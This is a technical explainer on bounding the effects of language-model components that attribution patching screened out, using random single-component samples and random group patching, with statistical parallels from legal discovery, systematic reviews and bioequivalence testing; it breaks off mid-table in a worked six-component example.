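# Using random samples to bound the effects of model components that a cheap search screened out

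## What can a cheap search for important components miss?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their behaviour. Much of the work on language models begins with localisation, which means finding the parts of a model that cause a given behaviour, such as naming the country a city belongs to. Researchers can test any single part directly by changing it and observing the output, but a large model has far too many parts to test them all. They usually compute a fast approximate score for every part, then directly test only those that score highest. Some of the low-scoring parts they leave untested may matter a great deal. To limit this risk, researchers can test a random sample of those parts and use the results to bound the effects that the rest could have.

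### Activation patching and its cost

A transformer, the usual type of language model, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and neurons, which process the information at a single position. Heads use vectors called queries, keys and values. The match between the query at one position and the key at another determines an attention weight, which controls how much of the second position's value the head carries over. A component, or node, is any such unit whose activation (the number or vector it computes on a given text) a researcher can replace on its own. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two components.

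Activation patching measures what one component contributes. It needs a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a contrasting prompt that supplies replacement activations. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use two prompts whose correct completion is the country a city is in, with Barcelona as the city in the clean prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. The researcher runs the model on the Beijing prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on the Barcelona prompt, overwriting one component's activation with the stored one and letting all later layers recompute. If the probability of "Spain" falls sharply, the component mattered. Other names for the method include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

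In symbols, write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the contrasting prompt, M for the model and L for a metric, meaning a single number computed from the model's output. The effect of component n on this pair is

I(n; x, x′) = L(M(x with n set to n(x′))) − L(M(x)),

where n(x′) is the component's activation on the contrasting prompt. Where there are several prompt pairs, I(n) is the average over them, and the size of the effect is |I(n)|. The formula works equally well when n stands for a set of components patched together. Averaging has a cost of its own: a component that matters on one prompt only, for example because it responds to one particular name, can end up with a small I(n).

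Kramár and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the correct next token as their metric. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An effect of +1 nat means the patch divided the correct token's probability by e, about 2.72, and an effect of +0.1 nats means it reduced the probability by about 10%. A negative effect means the patch made the correct token more likely.

Each measurement takes one forward pass, which is one run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At an assumed rate of a thousand forward passes a second, patching each node once would take about a month for one prompt pair and about ten years for 120 pairs, the size of one of the sets that the paper uses on smaller models.

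### The cheap score

Attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed as a fast substitute, replaces all these runs with a linear approximation. A backward pass, the same reverse computation that models use in training, gives the slope of the metric with respect to every activation at once. AtP multiplies that slope by the distance the patch would move the activation:

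Î(n; x, x′) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L(M(x))/∂n,

with the slope taken at the clean prompt and the dot standing for an inner product when the activation is a vector. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield the estimate for every component in the model. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, Nanda put the speed-up at about 30,000 for a model called GPT-2 XL, on a 100-token prompt with one patch for each head at each position. For several prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, so that errors of opposite sign do not cancel.

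The approximation is good enough to be useful. Attribution methods are among the best at locating the components behind a task in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods across four tasks and five models. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Its quality also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions (Pearson r = 0.089). Success on one model is therefore weak evidence that the search will work on another.

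### Why verification does not find the missed components

The standard procedure scores every component with AtP, ranks them by the size of their scores, and measures only the top K exactly, using activation patching. Kramár and colleagues call this exact measurement "verification". The remaining r components form the screened-out set, R.

If AtP gives a high score to a component that does almost nothing, this false positive enters the top K, and the researcher finds the error by patching it, which takes one forward pass. If AtP gives a low score to a component with a large effect, this false negative, or missed component, stays in R, where the procedure never patches it. The K exact measurements give little evidence about missed components. They may well shrink towards zero near rank K, but the list is ordered by estimated effect, and missed components are the ones whose estimates are wrong.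 Only measuring all of R would show for certain whether it contains any, and the search was meant to avoid running that many forward passes.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an attention head in GPT-2, L4H11, that helps the model notice that a name has already appeared. On a task that depends on repeated names, the head ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who verified only the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have missed it. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) still treats verifying the largest estimates as a strong baseline, but notes that a large effect does not mean a large error. In its GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

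### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of false negatives. One is attention saturation. When only one key changes, the attention weight on it follows an S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z measures how well the key matches the query relative to the other keys. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so its slope is almost zero when the weight is close to 1, even though a large enough change in the key would lower the weight.

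Suppose z = 8 on the clean prompt, which gives an attention weight of 0.9997. Patching in the key from the contrasting prompt moves z to −2 and the weight to 0.119. If the metric rises by 3 nats for each unit of attention weight lost, the true effect is 3 × (0.9997 − 0.119) = 2.64 nats. The slope of the curve at z = 8 is only 0.000335, so AtP predicts a fall in weight of 10 × 0.000335 = 0.00335 and an effect of 0.010 nats, which is about 260 times too small. On Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially, which is what saturation would produce.

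Cancellation can make AtP underestimate a component's effect even without a flat region. A component can influence the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its activation. Suppose the direct effect is +2.00 nats and the indirect effect is −1.80 nats, so the true total is +0.20. If AtP gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 11%, it estimates the indirect effect as −1.998 nats and the total as 0.002 nats, which is a hundred times too small. The same 11% error would be harmless if the two effects had the same sign.

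There is some evidence that this happens too. For three neurons that AtP badly underrated, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among all neurons with a direct connection to the output. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, its indirect effects must have cancelled each other.

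The paper's improved method, AtP*, adds a correction for each cause. The QK fix recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A cancellation that depends on one layer therefore cannot hide the component in every repetition. In the saturation example, the QK fix recovers the full 2.64 nats because everything after the attention weight is linear by construction. In the cancellation example, if the model has 21 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them, GradDrop raises the estimate from 0.002 to about 0.10 nats. This is still half the true value, but it may well be enough to move the component into the verified set.

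Kramár and colleagues do not guarantee that AtP* avoids all false negatives, so they provide a separate diagnostic that patches random groups of the remaining components to bound the largest effect among them. Zhang and Wang call earlier fixes structurally incomplete because, in their analysis, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from curvature at the patched component. This criticism applies more to the QK fix than to GradDrop, which alters the path through later layers but is still a linear estimate. It also rests on analysis rather than a direct comparison, since Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their tests because it works at a different granularity. Later corrections, including theirs, reduce the error of attribution patching but do not show that any particular unmeasured component has a small effect.

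### Four meanings of "what was missed"

A researcher who asks how much the search missed may have any of four quantities in mind: the largest |I(n)| in R, the number of components in R whose effect reaches some threshold θ, the sum of |I(n)| over R, or the effect of patching all of R at once. They can differ a good deal even in a set of five components. Take these illustrative effects:

| Component | Effect when patched alone (nats) |
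|---|---|
| A | +0.30 |
| B | −0.25 |
| C | +0.05 |
| D | 0 |
| E | 0 |

Components D and E perform the same function, and the model needs only one of them. Patching either alone doesn't change the metric, because the other still performs that function, but patching both raises the metric by 2.00 nats. We assume there are no other interactions.

The largest missed effect is 0.30 nats, from component A. Two components, A and B, reach the threshold θ = 0.1. The sum of the sizes is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.60 nats. Patching all five components together changes the metric by 0.30 − 0.25 + 0.05 + 2.00 = 2.10 nats, seven times the largest single effect. Without D and E, the joint effect would be 0.10 nats, a third of A's effect alone, because the effects of A and B have opposite signs. The joint effect can therefore be far above or far below the largest single effect.

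The relevant quantity depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. The largest effect matters for the claim that the search missed no key component. The number above θ measures how incomplete a list of important components is, and the sum shows how much influence may be spread across components whose individual effects are too small to notice. The joint effect matters for whether the K selected components can sustain the behaviour without the rest. This is close to what Mueller and colleagues call faithfulness, which they test by replacing the activations of everything outside a selected circuit and checking how much of the model's behaviour remains.

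The joint effect needs no sampling, since one forward pass per prompt pair measures it exactly. But it cannot replace the other three, as A and B show. Nor can the other three replace it, because patching components one at a time would never reveal D and E, whose separate effects are zero. Nanda makes the same point about any circuit of the form "A or B", and describes heads in GPT-2 Small that compensate when another head stops working.

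An upper bound on the sum also bounds the largest effect, which can't exceed the sum, and the number of components that reach θ, which can't exceed the sum divided by θ. An upper bound on the largest effect limits the sum only to r times that bound, which is very loose when r is large.

### A running example

We can compare sampling methods on equal terms by using one set of illustrative figures. The screened-out set R has r = 1,000,000 components, and the budget is 10,000 forward passes. There is only one prompt pair, so measuring a component's effect exactly takes one pass, with no averaging over prompts. The metric is the negative log-probability of the correct next token, and all effects are in nats. Measuring a different component with each pass would cover 1% of R.

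With a million components in R, the four quantities can differ widely. If every component had an effect of 0.001 nats, a change of a tenth of a percent in the token's probability, the largest effect would be 0.001 nats and the sum would be 1,000 nats. Even if we proved that no component reaches 0.1 nats, the sum could still be almost 100,000 nats. If instead ten components had effects of +0.5 nats each and the other 999,990 had none, the sum would be only 5 nats, but patching any one of the ten would cut the probability of the correct token by 39%.

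## What does patching a random sample one component at a time prove?

The simplest check on the screened-out set R is to draw s of its r components at random, patch each one alone and record the size of its effect. Kramár and colleagues compare patching in random order with other search methods, and call it "necessarily inefficient" for finding the largest components. But a random sample supports conclusions about the unpatched components that do not depend on how well AtP works, because a component that AtP badly underrated is as likely to enter the sample as any other. These conclusions also do not depend on additivity, because the researcher never patches two components together.

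### How many large components can a clean sample miss?

Suppose the researcher fixes a threshold θ in advance, say 0.1 nats, and calls a sample clean if none of its s measured effects reaches θ. If k components in R have effects of at least θ, how likely is a clean sample?

Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(r, s) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(r − k, s) of them avoid all k large components. So

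P(clean sample) = C(r − k, s) / C(r, s) ≈ (1 − s/r)^k.

The approximation treats the large components as independent, each with probability 1 − s/r of being left out of the sample. The exact probability that all of them are left out is slightly smaller, because once one is left out, the others are a little more likely to be in the sample.

The more large components there are, the less likely a clean sample becomes. A clean sample therefore rules out every k that would have made it rarer than α, the error rate the researcher accepts. Setting (1 − s/r)^k equal to α and solving for k gives an upper confidence bound of about

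k ≤ (r/s) · ln(1/α).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the bound is roughly 3r/s. This is the rule of three from statistics. If something never happens in s trials, its rate is below about 3/s with 95% confidence. For example, if none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is below about 1 in 500, with the same confidence.

In the running example, r is 1,000,000 and s is 10,000. The short formula gives just under 300, and the exact one gives 298. If 299 or more components reached θ, fewer than 5% of random samples would contain none of them. So 10,000 forward passes that all give effects below θ show with 95% confidence that at most 298 of the million components reach θ. This bound doesn't depend on the value of θ, so if every sampled effect is below 0.001 nats, the same limit of 298 applies to components with effects of at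 least 0.001 nats.

The sample gives a limit of 298 in a million, but it is very poor at finding any particular component. If exactly one component in R has a large effect, the sample contains it with probability s/r, or 1%. Finding it with 95% probability takes 950,000 draws, which is nearly an exhaustive search. If ten components had effects of +0.5 nats each and the rest had none, 10,000 draws would still miss all ten about 90% of the time.

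For a clean sample, the table below gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the number of components that reach θ. The last column is for the neuron nodes of Chinchilla 70B.

| Components patched, s | r = 100,000 | r = 1,000,000 | r = 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 297 | 2,989 | about 8.08 million |
| 10,000 | 28 | 298 | about 809,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 (all patched) | 28 | about 80,900 |
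| 1,000,000 | – | 0 (all patched) | about 8,090 |
| Draws needed to rule out even one | 95,000 | 950,000 | 2.565 billion |

Running ten times as many passes cuts the number of large components the sample could have missed to roughly a tenth. At a thousand passes a second, a million draws from the Chinchilla nodes would take about 17 minutes and could still miss up to about 8,000 large components.

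These figures assume one prompt pair. With 120 pairs, the budget of 10,000 passes covers only 83 components. If none of the 83 sampled from a million has a large effect, the million could still contain about 35,400 components that do.

The sample is still useful if one of its 10,000 effects reaches θ. The best estimate is then that 100 components in total have effects that large, and the same reasoning, applied to the probability of drawing at most one of them, gives a 95% upper bound of about 470. The researcher has also found a component that the search missed.

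### Using the largest sampled effect as the threshold

Researchers may not have a natural value for θ. They might draw 10,000 components, find that the largest effect is 0.04 nats, and only then ask how many components in R have effects above 0.04. The statistical guarantee still holds in this case, although choosing a threshold after seeing the data usually invalidates such a guarantee.

If the sample contains any of the 299 components with the largest effects in R, its largest effect is at least as big as the 299th largest in R, so at most 298 components in R can have larger effects. The claim fails only if the sample misses all 299, which happens with probability just under 5%. This argument holds for any distribution of effects.

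Statisticians call this kind of limit a distribution-free tolerance limit. It bounds a quantile, which is a value that a given share of the population does not exceed. Here, with 95% confidence, at least 99.97% of the components in R have effects no larger than 0.04 nats. The limit does not bound the effects of the remaining 0.03%, which are the same 298 components as before.

*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* credits Wilks with the first satisfactory way to set such limits, and Robbins with proving that only order statistics, the values at given positions in the sorted sample, can supply them. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls the conservatism of Wilks's method a major drawback. The true confidence tends to exceed the stated one, particularly in small samples, because positions in a sorted list are whole numbers. With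 10,000 draws the difference is negligible, since the true confidence is 95.05% instead of 95%.

Nuclear engineers have used this method for decades to set safety limits. They simulate a reactor accident many times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result as the limit. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) traces the practice to the German nuclear safety institute GRS in the early 1990s. Bounding the 95% quantile with 95% confidence takes 59 runs, and bounding the 99% quantile with the same confidence takes 299.

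Their experience also shows how easily people can mistake such a limit for the largest possible value. In *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013), a first sample of 59 runs had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of a thousand further samples of the same size had a higher one. This is consistent with the guarantee, which requires only that about 95% of such maxima lie above the 95% quantile. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* nevertheless calls it a remarkable weakness of the method that repeating the search can easily give a higher limit. The objection is fair if the safety case needs an upper bound that no accident will exceed. A researcher who wants to say that AtP missed nothing important needs the same kind of bound.

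### Why a small uniform sample cannot bound the maximum

Comparing two populations shows why no formula can bound the largest effect from the same 10,000 measurements.

In the first population, all million components have exactly zero effect. The second is identical except that one component has an effect of size B. Suppose a rule turns any sample into an upper bound U on the largest effect in R, and that for every possible population, U is correct in at least 95% of draws.

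In the second population, the rule must give a U of at least B in 95% of draws, but only 1% of draws include the unusual component. Even if U is at least B in all of those, it must also be at least B in draws that miss the component, and these must make up at least 94% of all draws. Draws that miss the component contain only zeros, like every draw from the first population, so the rule gives the same U in both. Therefore, U is at least B in at least 94% of draws from the first population.

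Because B could be any number, the rule must return an infinite bound in at least 94% of draws from a population in which no component has any effect. In general, a valid bound must be infinite with probability at least 1 − α − s/r. This minimum probability reaches zero only when s/r is 1 − α, which is again 950,000 draws in the running example.

The proof applies to every method of analysing the sample, including averages, bootstraps and neural networks, because it doesn't depend on how U is calculated. A researcher can avoid its conclusion only by using information from outside the sample or by changing how they choose what to patch.

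One kind of outside information is a cap, a value that a component's effect is known in advance not to exceed. With a cap, U can be finite, but in 94% of draws in the two-population example it must still equal the cap, which the researcher knew before patching anything. The negative log-probability has a natural cap in only one direction. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, a patch can raise it to at most 1, so no effect can be more negative than −0.22 nats. A patch can lower the probability arbitrarily close to zero, so harmful effects have no limit.

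The researcher can also assume a shape for the tail of the distribution of effects and extrapolate. Or they can sample suspicious components more often than others, or patch many components in each pass so that every component is tested.

### Discarded documents in legal discovery

Lawyers have argued about the same test for years. In litigation, each side must hand over its relevant documents, but collections are often too large to read in full. Reviewers therefore use keyword searches or machine-learning tools to select which documents to read. The null set consists of the documents that were not selected and any that reviewers read and rejected.

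Searchers are poor judges of what they have missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes an experiment that Blair and Maron published in 1985. Lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found an average of 20% across 51 topics.

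In an elusion test, someone reads a random sample of the null set to check for relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In the strictest version of the test, the search passes only if the sample contains no relevant documents. *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012) calls this an "accept-on-zero" quality test. A passing sample corresponds to a clean sample of components, in which none has an effect of at least θ.

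e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) claims that the sample makes the number of missed documents known, at least within a range. That is correct, but the range can be wide. Lawyers often use samples of about 2,400, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces to the 2,399 documents needed to estimate elusion within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. By the count bound above, if a sample of 2,399 from a null set of a million documents contains no relevant ones, the null set could still contain up to about 1,250.

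A 2023 patent dispute, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows that a low rate can still mean a large number of missed documents. After a repeated search that produced 54 documents, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. One additional search term then turned up 28 more. More were to be expected, because the sample scales up to about 490 relevant documents, and applying the count bound to two hits gives an upper limit of about 1,550. The court-appointed special master noted that where the null set is large and relevant documents are scarce, the parties may want further searches despite a low elusion rate.

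Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, also objects that accept-on-zero tests reject good searches. The tests are attractive because they need far fewer documents than a direct estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. If 1% of a collection is relevant, estimating recall directly takes about 40,000 documents, while an accept-on-zero test for 70% recall takes about 1,200. But Dimm calculates that the test is more likely to reject a search than to accept it unless recall is above 94%. A single borderline document can also reverse the result, and a reviewer who expects to find nothing relevant may be inclined to mark that document as not relevant.

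Retesting after a failed test is more troubling. Lewis and colleagues describe a common practice in which the team adds the failed sample to the software's training data, continues the review and retests until a sample passes. Each test can pass by luck, so more tests make a lucky pass more likely. In the running example, suppose 299 components reach θ. One sample has about a 5% chance of containing none of them, but the chance that at least one of ten independent samples contains none is about 40%.

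Grossman and Cormack (2021) write in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that the usual samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success". They add that nobody can bound the error if the people judging the sample know how the documents were previously coded.

Most of these objections also apply to components. A search that missed 100 components, far fewer than the limit of 298, would produce a clean sample only 37% of the time. A researcher who keeps adjusting AtP and resampling until a sample is clean has the same problem with repeated tests as the lawyers. The objection about reviewers' judgement mostly doesn't apply, because a patch gives a number that the researcher can compare directly with θ.

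Lewis and colleagues propose a way to avoid the bias from repeated testing. Before the review starts, separate reviewers collect a random sample of, say, 14 relevant documents, without telling the main team which ones they are. The review stops once the team has found all 14. If the team had found less than 80% of the relevant documents, the chance that these included all 14 would be below 0.8^14, or 4.4%. The review therefore has at least 80% recall with 95% confidence, however often the team checks its progress. The method applies Wilks's argument to the order in which the team finds documents.

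Collecting the 14 components can take too many random draws. In one category that Lewis and colleagues tested, random sampling turned up about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. If one component in a thousand reached θ, finding 14 at random would take about 14,000 forward passes, more than the whole budget in the running example.

### Unread papers in systematic reviews

Reviewers conducting a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question, also have to decide when to stop screening. They may have thousands of abstracts to screen, and software can put the most promising ones first. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020), reviewers work through the ranked list for a while and then switch to random draws from the remaining papers. After each stage, they use a hypergeometric test to check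 whether recall could still be below a target such as 95%, and they stop when the test rejects that possibility at the chosen confidence level. The test uses the same C(r − k, s)/C(r, s) calculation, extended to samples with some hits.

The claim here is about recall, which depends on the number of relevant papers left unread, not just their proportion. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen point out that if 2% of the unread papers are relevant, the loss is small when few papers are unread and serious when many are.

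The test needs a larger sample when targets are rare. In one dataset, the software had found 45 of 47 relevant papers, with 5,029 papers still unread. To claim 95% recall, the reviewers had to rule out three or more relevant papers among the 5,029. By the clean-sample formula, that would take about 3,180 random draws with no relevant papers, or 63% of the unread papers. In another dataset, they only had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which would take about 690 such draws.

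Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on 21 datasets, with 100 runs on each. It missed the 95% recall target in 3.29% of runs, within the permitted 5%, and saved 15% of the screening work on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant papers in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs.

They acknowledge that they did not formally account for testing repeatedly as the sample grows, but argue from their results that this is a limited concern in practice. The 3.29% is weaker support than it looks, because in some runs the target had already been met when random sampling began, so stopping could not be a mistake. Their separate simulation of six scenarios is more convincing. Whenever sampling began below the target, the rule stopped too early in close to 5% of trials.

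A variant that treats the most recently screened papers as if they were a random sample did even better, missing the target in only 0.95% of runs. It assumes that papers the software ranked highly are at least as likely to be relevant as papers drawn at random. Doing the same for components would mean treating the lowest-ranked verified ones as a sample of R, but this relies on the AtP ranking that the sample was supposed to check.

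The wider field has been slow to adopt such rules. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteris*, note that the handbook of Cochrane, a leading producer of medical reviews, does not recommend stopping early. They want any stopping rule to specify a recall target, a confidence level and the assumptions behind it. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found that 57 of the 96 reviews that had excluded papers automatically did not specify when or why they stopped screening.

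Researchers can report a search for components in the same terms. Suppose verification finds 500 components that reach θ, and a random sample of 10,000 from R contains none. With 95% confidence, at most 298 more exist, so the search's recall is at least 500 out of 798, or 63%. To claim 95% recall, the researcher would have to show that at most 26 remain, which would take about 105,000 draws without a hit.

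## How can patching random groups bound the largest missed effect?

One-at-a-time sampling cannot bound the largest effect in R because it leaves most components unpatched. Group patching patches many components in each forward pass, so even a small budget covers every component many times. Kramár and colleagues call this subsampling and use it as their diagnostic for AtP*. But each pass yields only one number, the joint effect of perhaps thousands of components, so the researcher has to infer from many such numbers how large any single component's effect could be.

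If chance alone decides whether each component joins the patched group, then on average the passes that include component n differ from those that leave it out only in n itself. The same passes can therefore serve as a randomised trial for every component, even if there are a million.

### From random masks to an estimate for every component

A mask is the set of components to patch in one pass. The researcher chooses an inclusion probability p and a number of passes m, then repeats these steps m times:

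1. Draw a prompt pair at random. If there is only one, use it every time.
2. Draw a mask η, including each component independently with probability p.
3. Patch every component in η in a single forward pass and record the group's effect, I(η).
4. For each component in the mask, add 1 to its "in" count, I(η) to its "in" sum and I(η)² to its "in" sum of squares. For each component outside the mask, add the same amounts to its "out" totals.

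The researcher needs to keep only six running totals for each component, however large m is. Write c₊ and c₋ for the number of masks with and without component n. The estimate of its effect is the difference between two averages:

d(n) = (1/c₊) · Σ I(η) over masks with n − (1/c₋) · Σ I(η) over masks without n.

Let T be the sum of all the other components' effects. Under additivity, a mask without n has an expected effect of pT, because each other component is included with probability p. A mask with n has an expected effect of I(n) + pT, so the difference between the two is I(n). Additivity may not hold, because *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that separate patching scores need not predict the effect of patching components together.

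The running example has a million components and 10,000 passes. If p = 0.01, one of the two values that Kramár and colleagues tried, each mask contains about 10,000 components. Each component is in about 100 masks and outside about 9,900, and the chance that even one component is never patched is negligible.

Kramár and colleagues also tried dividing the components into fixed blocks, patching each block once, and then examining the components in the blocks with the largest effects. Fixed blocks help find large components but are less suited to proving that none remain, because two large effects of opposite sign can cancel within a block, and the researcher then has no reason to examine it. With random masks, most passes that include either of two such components include only one.

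The estimates from random masks are noisy because the other components in the mask change from pass to pass. The researcher can use the sums of squares to calculate how noisy each estimate is.

### Testing for the presence of a large effect

A conventional statistical test checks whether the data contradict the null hypothesis that an effect is zero. That would be the wrong test here because a researcher who ran only a few passes would get estimates so noisy that almost no component would show a significant effect. The poor experiment would then look like evidence that the search missed nothing.

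Kramár and colleagues therefore reverse the hypotheses. Their null hypothesis is that component n has a large effect, |I(n)| ≥ θ for a threshold θ, and they try to reject it. Noisy data now make rejection harder, so a researcher who runs too few passes cannot rule out large effects.

They call this form of null hypothesis unconventional, but drug regulators have long relied on the same reversal. Most generic drugs must be shown to be bioequivalent to the brand-name product, meaning roughly that the body absorbs them in the same way. Berger and Hsu (1996) note in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* that the goal is to show practical equivalence instead of the usual significant difference.

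The test compares the gap between θ and the estimate with the estimate's standard error. If s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the group effects with and without n,

SE(n) = √(s₊²/c₊ + s₋²/c₋) and t(n) = (θ − |d(n)|) / SE(n).

A large t means that the estimate is well below θ relative to the noise. The p-value is the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution exceeds t(n). This is Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances and sizes. That matters when one group has 100 masks and the other 9,900. The shape of the t distribution depends on its degrees of freedom, which the test approximates by

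ν = (s₊²/c₊ + s₋²/c₋)² / [(s₊²/c₊)²/(c₊ − 1) + (s₋²/c₋)²/(c₋ − 1)].

The t distribution has heavier tails when there are fewer degrees of freedom, so the estimate has to be further below θ before the test rejects. With 100 masks in one group, 9,900 in the other and similar variances, ν is about 101. Rejecting at the 5% level then requires a t of 1.66, close to the 1.645 for a normal distribution.

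The null hypothesis covers many possible values, including θ, 2θ and −θ. The test uses the value that is hardest to reject, which is θ with the same sign as d(n). Choosing the sign from the data doesn't raise the error rate. If the true effect is +θ, the test can wrongly reject only when |d(n)| is far below θ. Then d(n) is also far below θ, which happens with probability at most α.

### Why the largest p-value needs no correction

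The researcher now has a million p-values and wants one conclusion about R as a whole. The combined null hypothesis is that at least one component in R has an effect of θ or more. Kramár and colleagues use the largest individual p-value as the p-value for this hypothesis.

The researcher can run each of the million tests at level α, without correcting for multiple tests, because they can claim that R contains no large effect only if every test rejects. Researchers usually need a correction because a single rejection is enough to claim a discovery, and a million tests at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives if every null hypothesis were true. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests.

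The proof takes three lines:

1. If the combined null hypothesis is true, some component n* in R has |I(n*)| ≥ θ.
2. The largest p-value is at most α only if every p-value is at most α, including that of n*.
3. The test for n* is valid on its own, so P(largest p-value ≤ α) ≤ P(p-value of n* ≤ α) ≤ α.

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The combined null hypothesis is the union of the individual null hypotheses, and the combined rejection region is the intersection of the individual rejection regions. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) proves the general result with the same chain of inequalities. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is essential for group patching because every test uses the same m passes.

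A Bonferroni correction would keep the bound valid but make it unnecessarily loose. For a million components, it would raise the critical value from about 1.645 to 5.33 standard errors.

*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) agrees that α needs no reduction, because the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the combined hypothesis wrongly. Raising α for the individual tests would be a mistake when checking for missed components, though the paper says researchers may do so because requiring all the tests to reject makes success unlikely. Suppose, as the researcher fears, that one component has an effect of exactly θ and the other 999,999 have effects so small that their tests almost always reject. The chance of wrongly clearing R is then almost the same as the chance that the one remaining test rejects, so setting α at 20% for each test would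 give false reassurance about 20% of the time. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* proves that the combined error rate does reach α under suitable conditions.

### From a test to a bound

The upper confidence bound is the smallest threshold θ that the test can rule out. As θ increases, every t(n) increases and every p-value falls, so if the test rules out one threshold, it also rules out every higher one. Kramár and colleagues find the cut-off by binary search, repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

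It can also be written directly. Let q(n) be the critical value of the t distribution for component n, 1.66 in the running example at 95% confidence. The test for n rejects when θ is at least

U(n) = |d(n)| + q(n) · SE(n),

and all the tests reject when θ is at least the largest U(n) in R. That maximum is the bound.

The researcher can choose θ after seeing the data. Let M be the true largest effect in R. The bound can be below M only if the test rejects the hypothesis that some component has an effect of at least M. That hypothesis is true, so the test rejects it with probability at most α.

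### A case with six components and eight masks

The following invented case is small enough to work by hand. R has six components. Component 1 has an effect of +0.30 nats, component 2 has −0.10, component 3 has +0.05, and components 4, 5 and 6 have none. Effects are exactly additive, there is one prompt pair, and p is 0.5. The researcher knows none of the effects and draws eight masks:

| Mask | Components patched | Group effect (nats) |
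|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 5 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 6 | +0.35 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1, 4 | +0.30 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | +0.25 |
| 8 | 5, 6 | 0.00 |

Component 1 is in masks 1, 3, 5 and 7, whose effects are 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.275. The other four masks have effects of 0.05, −0.10, −0.05 and 0, with a mean of −0.025. The estimate is 0.275 − (−0.025) = 0.300.

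In each group, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 0.0125. Dividing by 3, one less than the count, gives a variance of 0.00417. The standard error is √(0.00417/4 + 0.00417/4) = 0.0456. With equal counts and variances, ν is 6 and the critical value at 95% confidence is 1.943. So U(1) = 0.300 + 1.943 × 0.0456 = 0.389 nats.

The same calculation for all six gives:

| Component | True effect | Mean with | Mean without | Estimate | Standard error | ν | U(n) |
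|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | 0.275 | −0.025 | +0.300 | 0.046 | 6.0 | 0.389 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 | −0.100 | 0.124 | 6.0 | 0.341 |
| 3 | +0.05 | 0.150 | 0.100 | +0.050 | 0.129 | 6.0 | 0.301 |
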